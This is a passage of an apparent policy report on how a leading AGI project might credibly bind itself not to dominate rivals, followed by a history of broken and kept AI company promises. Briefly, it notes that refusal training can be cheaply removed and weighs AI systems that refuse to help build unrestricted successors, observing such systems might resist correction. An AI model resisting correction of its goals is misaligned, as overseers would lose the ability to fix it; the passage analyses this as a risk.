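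Reducible costs are more promising. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters before a war. It pays for them at once, but they will reduce its losses if it fights, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest apply the idea in reverse to promises of peace. The leader would hand over a deposit and recover it only by keeping its word. In the game, the deposit must be at least 100, the same as the penalty for tying hands. Other people would already hold the deposit, so they would not have to find the courage to punish a dominant state if it broke its word.

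Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10 out of 10 and threatened war over territory. All four signals made the threat more believable at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did at a cost of 2.

This is weak evidence about AI, because the participants were ordinary Americans judging a threat, not a foreign government judging a promise. But it is a little worrying that they found expensive sunk costs convincing. If officials react the same way, a wealthy and aggressive leader could gain their trust by spending money.

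### Who would punish a broken promise

Leaders usually bind themselves to a promise by making it in public. If they break it, voters may turn against the government and other states may stop trusting the country. Political scientists call these losses audience costs.

Audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for breaking their public word, work better for threats than for promises of peace. A president who backs down from a threat looks weak, but one who promises to leave an enemy alone and then defeats it may look strong. Yoder reports experiments in which audience costs were weaker for reassuring promises than for threats, or did not appear at all. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which found that such costs can make promises credible. None of this research can show how voters would respond to a victory that made their country permanently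 dominant.

Allies might object even if voters did not, because a state that breaks one promise may break others. Yoder thinks they could seriously hurt the leader only if it valued them, they could manage without it, and they disapproved of the breach. Allies that depend on the leader for protection can't easily leave, and those that share its enemy may welcome the breach. States also usually punish one another through trade and diplomacy over many years, but Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need either.

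Patell and Guest think that by conquering its rivals, the United States would still give up the chance to be an admired country that had simply grown richer and more inventive than everyone else. Many leaders would care about losing that chance, but the promise is meant to protect other countries from the leaders who would not.

A penalty also has to fall on the people who make the decision. Powell describes a government that starts a war because victory would help the ruling faction stay in power, even though the country would be better off without the war. Trade sanctions or a lost deposit might not deter such a faction, since other people would bear most of the loss.

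Honest leaders can have good reasons to avoid strong promises. A leader who publicly adopted pacifism would find it hard to attack anyone, but their country would be less safe from third parties. Yoder argues that many reassuring signals have this drawback, so honest states often choose weaker signals that dishonest states can easily copy.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

If a rival had to be certain of its own safety, these difficulties would probably make the promise useless. Patell and Guest reply that the rival only has to fear the leader less than it fears a war.

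As in the earlier calculation about preventive attacks, the rival waits as long as the chance of domination is below the loss from a war divided by the loss from domination. In the game, a war is a loss of 30 and domination a loss of 100, so the threshold is 30%. This report supplies these numbers, which are not in Patell and Guest's paper.

Even a safeguard that will probably fail can therefore prevent a war. For example, a rival might attack if it sees a 35% chance that the leader will dominate it, but wait if it sees a 28% chance. The leader could lower the chance from 35% to 28% by adopting a safeguard that has only a one-in-five chance of preventing domination.

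This is a good reply to the view that imperfect restraint is pointless, but the threshold depends on how much the rival would lose by attacking. If it could stop the project through sabotage and lose only 5, it would wait only if the chance of domination was below 5%. A modest safeguard might therefore prevent a missile strike but not a cyberattack.

The leader has prevented a war without becoming trustworthy, and the rival in the example still faces a 28% chance of domination. This matters most to countries too weak to attack. Yoder observes that a state has reason to reassure others only if they could otherwise harm it. A dominant project could ignore small countries' fears without risking a war, so those countries need a safeguard that works after the leader has won.

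A rival's fear may also rise suddenly. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it. They think a rival would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it became obvious that the leader's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then the leader might have only weeks to reassure the rival.

### Sovereignty rules in model specifications

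A binding device is anything that keeps the leader to its promise after the leader no longer wants to keep it. Patell and Guest describe several, including some that depend on technology nobody has built.

One of the simpler proposals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems. The United States has already accepted the principle in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China, so the text need not be controversial. If the president ordered an attack, the AI would refuse to help.

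A foreign government would have to verify that the model follows the published document and that the armed forces use the same version. Both are difficult. Users often get models to do things the developers tried to prevent. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A foreign inspector could test a model thoroughly and still know very little about a copy that the air force altered the next day.

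The government could make such changes harder to hide by auditing every removal of the rule, limiting how many people may use a model without it, and following a public procedure for changing the specification. Patell and Guest expect this to add only a minor burden. An aggressive government would then have to break its own procedures, which might lead to leaks and resignations, but it could still do so if it were determined.

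### Legislative control of force

A legislature could require its own approval before the government uses a decisive advantage. The promise would then depend on several hundred people instead of one, and a new president could not cancel it alone.

American law gives Congress less control than this. According to Patell and Guest, presidents sometimes use limited force without asking Congress first. The War Powers Resolution then requires them to report within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", and that the 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war under the Constitution. A decisive attack could be over well before the 60-day limit.

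A stronger law would require a vote before any attack designed to prevent retaliation, including a secret attack or one that used no soldiers. Foreign governments could read the law, but they would also have to verify that legislators knew which weapons existed. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through special access programmes, and it can limit information about some of them to a few senior members of Congress and staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending that restriction for weapons derived from AI, but they warn that the change might lead foreign governments to think such weapons were coming.

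Legislative control can fail because the president ignores the law or because the legislature approves the attack. Legislators can change their minds, just as a president can, and a vote to defeat a hated rival at almost no risk might be popular. Legislative control therefore protects better against one ambitious leader than against a shift in what most of the country wants.

### Chips held abroad

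The leader could use escrow, depositing something valuable with another country and forfeiting it if the leader broke its promise. The main difficulty is deciding when to return the deposit, because an aggressive leader would wait until it had the deposit back before breaking the promise.

Patell and Guest's solution is a deposit of AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. It would never need to take them home, so the deposit could last indefinitely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Another possibility is to return the deposit a fixed time after the leader reaches some level of AI, which could give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

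Rivals would have to verify how much of the leader's computing power was abroad and whether the host could disable it. If the leader had plenty of chips at home or in secret data centres, it would lose little if the host disabled the rest. A deposit that seemed enormous at first might also become unimportant as AI made the country richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical objects.

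The leader might also use its new power to take the chips back. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. That is harder than attacking the rival alone, but a state with a decisive advantage might manage it. An honest leader could also face a risk, since the host could threaten to seize the chips over an unrelated quarrel.

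### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1986 the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that make them useless or nearly useless for attack. Ideally, such a weapon would work only after an enemy had attacked. The locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain individual officers, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the whole government.

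Rivals would need to know that the limits were real, that the leader could not remove them, and that it was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the leader's forces. A country with 1,000 defensive missiles and 200 unrestricted ones could still attack with the 200.

The weapon would have to detect correctly whether an attack had taken place. The leader might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Each side would also be tempted to negotiate for a test it secretly knew how to cheat. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier to agree on, because a weapon that must not work inside a certain country only has to determine its own location.

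Even a defensive weapon can help an aggressor. If the leader's missile defence could stop any retaliation, the leader could attack with other weapons without being hit in return. Rivals would therefore have to judge the leader's forces as a whole.

### Automatic penalties

The leader could arrange for a penalty that takes effect automatically, instead of relying on a foreign host to punish it. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. If reliable evidence showed that the leader had attacked first, some of its AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure would lock or stop working.

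One comparison is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party to the agreement could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member therefore could not veto their return.

Everyone would have to agree on what evidence should trigger the penalty and verify that neither side could fake or suppress that evidence. The leader would want a way to cancel the penalty, because otherwise a false alarm could cripple its defences when it had done nothing wrong and cause a disaster. But an aggressive leader would use the same procedure to escape the penalty. The more severe the penalty, the more certain the leader would have to be that nobody could trigger it by fraud.

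The penalty might also come too late or hit the wrong things. If the attack succeeded within hours, the leader could repair its data centres afterwards with no rival left to stop it. A temporary lock would be safer for an honest leader but would deter an aggressive one less.

### Foreclosure guarantees and successor systems

The penalties discussed so far must be large enough to outweigh the gain from domination. A foreclosure guarantee avoids that problem by making the leader unable to dominate its rivals, however much it wants to. In the two versions Patell and Guest discuss, the leader's AI systems either lack the abilities that would produce a decisive advantage or have them but always refuse to use them for conquest.

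Rivals would have to verify that every advanced system they knew about had these limits and that no secret systems existed. The second is much harder to verify and might require tracking most of the large-scale computing in the country. The leader would also worry that inspectors could learn how to build equally capable AI.

A ban on dangerous abilities might also fail because ordinary research can contribute to weapons. An AI system that refuses to design weapons could still discover a new material or a better sensor, which human engineers could then use in a weapon. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep its AI from doing a great deal of useful research. Few governments would accept that, but a guarantee that allowed the research would be incomplete.

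The most awkward problem is that an AI system that would never help to conquer a country might still help to train a successor that would. AI systems already help people to build later ones. The other devices have the same weakness, since the leader could build new weapons without shields or new data centres without automatic penalties.

Patell and Guest suggest that each AI system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. If this worked every time, the promise would pass from one generation to the next. But developers can't yet make even one generation behave reliably. They also need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a system that resisted changes to its guarantee might resist other corrections. A malicious government could use the same technique to make its own principles permanent.

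Patell and Guest suggest that the discovery of any unrestricted successor could itself trigger the automatic penalty, but this would not help if the successor went undetected.

### Combining safeguards in time

No single commitment device seems strong enough, so Patell and Guest recommend using several. In the hardest case, where everyone is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage, they think a credible promise might require both a major political effort and technical breakthroughs.

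Adding safeguards helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the leader has to get past three safeguards, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. But if there is a 40% chance that the leader has a secret data centre that would let it avoid all three, its chance of escaping them is at least 40%, however many more safeguards of the same kind it adopts. Finding hidden systems therefore probably deserves more effort than designing further penalties.

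The leader also has to adopt the safeguards while its rivals can still inspect them and object. Technical limits may take years to develop, but a lead in AI might become decisive within months. Like an early promise, an early law on AI weapons would alarm rivals less than a later one would.

Rivals can learn something about the leader's intentions for themselves. Yoder describes two ways a declining state can learn more about a rising one. It can oppose the rising state to a limited extent whatever that state does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Or it can withdraw from a region and watch how the rising state behaves with more freedom. With AI, a rival could watch how the leader treats weaker countries while the leader has a smaller advantage, such as a temporary lead in cyberweapons. A broken promise would be strong evidence of the leader's intentions. Good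 behaviour would be weaker evidence, because a patient aggressor could behave well too.

AI might eventually make commitments easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI could allow countries to bind themselves, which would create new opportunities for cooperation. The same ability would also help countries coerce one another, since a state that can bind itself to keep a promise can bind itself to carry out a threat. A rival would also have to trust the AI that enforced the leader's promise, even though the leader would probably have built it.

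## What AI companies have promised and later changed

No AGI project has become dominant, so nobody can yet observe whether one would keep its word. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all made public promises about profits, power or weapons, and each has since come under pressure to change them. Their conduct is some evidence of how long such promises last while other people can still object.

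### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit funded by donations. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", and to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also wrote that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A fiduciary, like a trustee, must put someone else's interests first. But humanity cannot sue to enforce this duty, so it had the same weakness as Truman's "sacred trust".

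OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

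OpenAI's charter promises that if a project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a follower with no enmity towards the leader behaves this way. A leader that believed the promise could take every precaution. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was ahead. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI and a competitor each had a 60% chance of building AGI in that time, the competitor would meet the trigger, but OpenAI could answer that it was just as close and keep competing.

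When OpenAI began to take money from investors in 2019, it made them sign agreements that its duty to the Charter came before their returns. The agreements stopped investors from complaining if OpenAI followed the Charter at their expense, but gave nobody a right to complain if it didn't.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI's mission is still to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The promise about concentrated power also remains, in different words. OpenAI says it will resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and Altman adds that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs".

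The promise to assist a safer rival is missing. In the closest passage, OpenAI predicts that it will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is a forecast, not a commitment, and it describes a joint effort in which nobody has to drop out. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI likewise proposed that all companies slow down together under common capability limits.

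Under "adaptability", Altman reserves the right to change these positions as OpenAI learns more. For example, he says OpenAI might restrict what users can do for a period in order to make society more resilient. He promises that the company will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he does not meet that standard in the statement itself, since he neither mentions nor explains the removal of the assistance promise.

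There is a respectable reason for dropping the promise, which Altman could have given in the principles in two sentences. According to Euronews (2026), he wrote on his personal blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He thought the answer was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". On that view, OpenAI should not help any single project finish first, however careful it is.

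OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the Charter. The day after Altman's post, the programmer Simon Willison checked the text and found it unchanged since at least March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Euronews nevertheless reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The company can choose to cite either the promise or its recent silence about it, and a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

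OpenAI has also changed other wording. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that the new principles put more weight on economic questions, such as who gains from automation, and less on the long-term risks that featured in the Charter. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, describes a similar shift in the short statement of purpose that OpenAI's nonprofit gives the tax authorities. Earlier versions referred to AI that "safely" benefits humanity and to freedom from the need to make money. Willison (2026) shows in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the 2024 version is one sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety or money.

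### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI made its most concrete promise about gains in March 2019, when it set up a company to raise money from investors. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap as a way to share the benefits of AGI and to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profits by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Unlike the Charter's duty to humanity, the cap specified a number and named a recipient.

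OpenAI and its investors could still renegotiate the cap on investors' returns. Press reports in 2023 described an agreement to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. He wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

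On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake has since fallen to about 22.5%, but it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

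Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that investors' claims were capped at a total of $100 billion and that investors had to receive this sum before the nonprofit received anything. The table ignores the extra shares and the later fall in the Foundation's stake.

| Total profits over time | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the company |
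|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $0 | $21 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

With ordinary shares, the nonprofit does better than it did under the profit cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI makes a fortune, which is the case the cap was meant for. Altman has been open that he removed the cap because he no longer expected a single dominant project. If OpenAI becomes that project after all, the cap will not return automatically.

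### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, were best placed to object. An American charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices. The two attorneys general then agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on several conditions:

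- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, had meanwhile tried to stop the restructuring in court. According to an April filing by OpenAI (2026), Musk asked for an injunction partly because the company might never get the attorneys general's approval. The judge refused. The two attorneys general won more than Musk did, though they did not save the cap.

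The Foundation's power to dismiss directors may be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which had full legal authority, dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of that board had gone. The last two sections treated staff as a check on a project's managers, but in this case the staff sided with the manager.

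### Microsoft's rights and the AGI clause

OpenAI also promised not to give Microsoft, its main investor, commercial rights to AGI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes what became of the clause. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft could interpret differently. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors,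 about $100 billion.

This test is easier to apply, but it measures earnings rather than capability. A system could outperform people at most work yet earn little because rivals sold similar systems cheaply. Another could earn $100 billion from advertising without being AGI.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026, the two companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged.

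Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Altman had promised the day before to be open about changes of principle, but readers had to infer this one from wording about payments.

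The clause was part of a binding contract, and for almost seven years Microsoft could not ignore it. But only OpenAI and Microsoft were parties to the contract, so once both wanted different terms, nobody else had a right to object, even though the clause was supposed to protect everyone else.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have established whether outsiders can enforce a founding promise. He filed it in federal court in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI had taken his donations to build AI for humanity and then turned itself into a business for private gain. In legal terms, he accused OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

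WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit if Musk had won. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity", the Daily Journal reported. Molo accepted that a charity may own a business, as a museum may own a gift shop, but argued that here the shop had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied that Musk's money had come without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce.

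The jury heard three weeks of testimony and reached a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026 in about two hours. It found that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than the three-year limit for his claims. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, and according to Fortune (2026) the court dismissed both claims as untimely.

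The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, or whether its founders' statements had created a legally enforceable one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* lists two other questions the jury never reached: whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, and whether Musk had lost his right to complain by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had already suggested that Musk would find it hard to win an appeal.

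The time limit for suing matters more than Musk's phrase suggests. OpenAI changed gradually, creating a capped-profit company in 2019, later taking larger investments from Microsoft, and moving to ordinary shares in 2025. Someone who sues over the first small departure from a promise may have little harm to show, but the time limit may start then, years before a serious breach. A written promise could avoid this by stating that each new breach starts a new period, or by naming a date on which the company must prove it has complied.

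### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made its promise under pressure from its staff. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms".

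Google said it would keep working with governments and armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and it warned that the list might change as it gained experience. No contract or law required Google to keep the pledge, but it still affected the company's decisions at first. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

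Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should be ahead. They argued that companies, governments and organisations that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

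Google replaced its list of things it would not build with a rule that lets it build a weapon if it considers the weapon lawful and well supervised. It explained the change publicly and fairly clearly, which OpenAI did not do for its assistance promise. But the pressure that had helped to produce Google's pledge had weakened by then. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 its staff did not force it to reverse course as they had in 2018.

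### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Managers changed the other promises because they wanted to. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a different test, because the company wanted to keep its promise and its own government objected.

Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

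On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's reasons went beyond the two prohibited uses. Its memorandum noted that Anthropic can alter Claude's safeguards and weights. It also described an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials feared that the company might disable its software during an operation. Anthropic suggested that officials had misunderstood the episode and said that it has no remote "kill switch".

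Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour on 27 August and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, a customer may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing a deal and criticising it in public. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

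The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Two of the three judges held that this requires no bad motive. They saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but said the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected the kill-switch argument, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use an old version indefinitely.

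Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse expects it to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the label under the 2018 law stays in place.

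Anthropic has kept both limits for nine months, even though doing so has hurt the company somewhat. This is the best evidence here that an AI company may honour a promise when breaking it would be easier. The evidence is limited because the Pentagon was one customer among many and the refusal may have won Anthropic admirers elsewhere. Amodei has also said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, so the company may lift that prohibition itself.

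Anthropic's promise to keep Claude out of surveillance and autonomous weapons has done less for the people it was meant to protect. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was moving its classified work to other companies' models. If those companies accept any lawful use, the Pentagon could still use AI for both purposes. A limit on what a government does with AI has to bind the government, or at least every company able to supply it.

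The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to build promises into AI systems. Patell and Guest want American models to refuse to help conquer another country. Under the majority's reading, a developer that trains such refusals into its models may create a supply chain risk by limiting what the product will do for the military. The Pentagon's case for excluding a company would then grow stronger as the company restricts its AI more firmly. Congress could fix this by protecting refusals that suppliers disclose in advance.

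### The defence that circumstances changed

All three companies could argue, as Altman does in *Our principles*, that nobody should follow a plan from 2018 regardless of what happens. A company that could never correct its early guesses would also be dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, because it did not know what the effects would be. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led to OpenAI's policy of releasing models step by step so that society can adapt.

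Some of the revisions are easy to defend on these grounds. OpenAI's founders did not know in 2015 how much computing power they would need, and donations would not have paid for it. The clause about Microsoft assumed that AGI would arrive at a single moment, which looks less realistic now that progress comes in many small steps. An independent panel was also a better judge of when AGI had arrived than OpenAI's board, which had an interest in the answer.

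Competition is a weaker excuse for changing these promises. OpenAI made its assistance promise because it feared a race, and Google drew up its list knowing that other companies would take the military contracts it turned down. Both companies made their promises for the race that later came, and a promise to stay out of a race means very little if it lapses once the race begins.

A project that becomes dominant will be in circumstances that nobody has experienced, so its managers will be able to defend breaking any earlier promise by saying, truthfully, that circumstances have changed. To guard against this, a declaration could state which changes would justify a revision and which would not. OpenAI could have written in 2019 that its profit cap might end if several companies were equally close to AGI, and would return if one of them pulled far ahead.

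### Which promises lasted

The promises differ most in who had the power to stop a change.

| Promise | Who could stop a change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a safer rival (2018) | Nobody outside OpenAI | Still posted in June 2026, but missing from the new principles |
| OpenAI's nonprofit controls the business (2019) | Two attorneys general | Kept, with added conditions |
| OpenAI caps investors' returns (2019) | The attorneys general, in part | Ended in October 2025 |
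| Microsoft's rights end at AGI (2019) | OpenAI or Microsoft | Ended by agreement in April 2026 |
| Google builds no weapons (2018) | Nobody outside Google | Ended in February 2025 |
| Claude is not for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance | Nobody outside Anthropic | Kept, despite the government's pressure |

The cap, the AGI clause and Google's pledge each lasted between six and a half and seven years. That is a long time for a technology company, but a promise about how to use a decisive advantage might have to last for decades.

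OpenAI capped investors' returns at an exact multiple and later removed the cap, while its vague promise to benefit humanity is still its mission. Vague promises last partly because a company can do almost anything without breaking them. Because the cap was precise, anyone can see that it is gone, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether OpenAI still benefits humanity.

Outside power seems to have mattered more. Nonprofit control survived because two officials could take OpenAI to court and had no stake in its profits. Microsoft also had a legal right, but used it to get better terms for itself. An objector therefore needs both the power to block a change and a reason to care about the people the promise protects. Anthropic's limits are the exception. They have lasted because its managers chose to keep them, and different managers could choose otherwise.

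Six promises from three companies are too few to support a general rule. They are also not a fair sample, because journalists write about promises that companies break or fight over and seldom about those they quietly keep.

A dominant project would face different pressures from these companies. OpenAI gave up its profit cap largely to attract investors, and Google cited international competition for its change. A dominant project would not need investors or have to keep up with rivals, so it could be more generous than these companies have been. But it would also have less to fear from attorneys general, customers or its own staff.

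## What democratic legitimacy requires a declaration to cover

Suppose the leading AI company publishes this declaration: "We will use our systems to shut down every other AI project in the world. Our board will then decide what people may do with AI." Suppose also that the company is sincere, that outsiders can verify this, and that it cannot go back on its plan. The declaration would be fully credible, but people would still have good reason to object, because nobody gave the company the right to make these decisions.

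A project that announces its plan is more honest than one that hides it, because people learn what is going to happen to them. But the announcement doesn't give the project authority to carry out the plan. It has that authority only if the people entitled to decide have given it permission.

Announcements still matter because people can't consent to a plan they have never heard of. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) compares consent to government with consent to other agreements, which is not real if one side used coercion or improperly withheld relevant information. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Neither claim was true, so people who supported the war for those reasons had not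 really consented to it. A project that won a vote by exaggerating how close a rival was to AGI would have an equally weak claim to consent.

### Kant's publicity test

In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. If revealing my plan would make everyone resist it, he reasoned, they would resist because the plan threatens them all with injustice.

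Two of Kant's examples resemble a dominant project and its rivals. In one, a large state wants to absorb a small state that divides its territory. If it published that principle, small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the prize, and the plan would fail. In the other, weaker states want to attack a neighbour that has become frighteningly strong but has not yet harmed them. If they published that principle, the neighbour would attack first. A leader's secret plan to absorb its rivals therefore fails Kant's test, and so does a rival's secret plan for a preventive attack.

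A plan can pass Kant's publicity test and still be unjust. Kant admitted this, noting that a state with decidedly superior power has no need to hide its intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of the despot's principles will pass. For example, a company with a one-month lead could not safely publish a plan to disable its competitors' computers, because they could still stop it. The same plan would be no fairer coming from a company that nobody could resist, but that company could publish it without risk.

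The test is therefore most useful before a project becomes dominant. Afterwards, people could ask whether the project could have published its plan while others were still strong enough to stop it. Under that version, a project at least could not make its plans acceptable simply by growing stronger.

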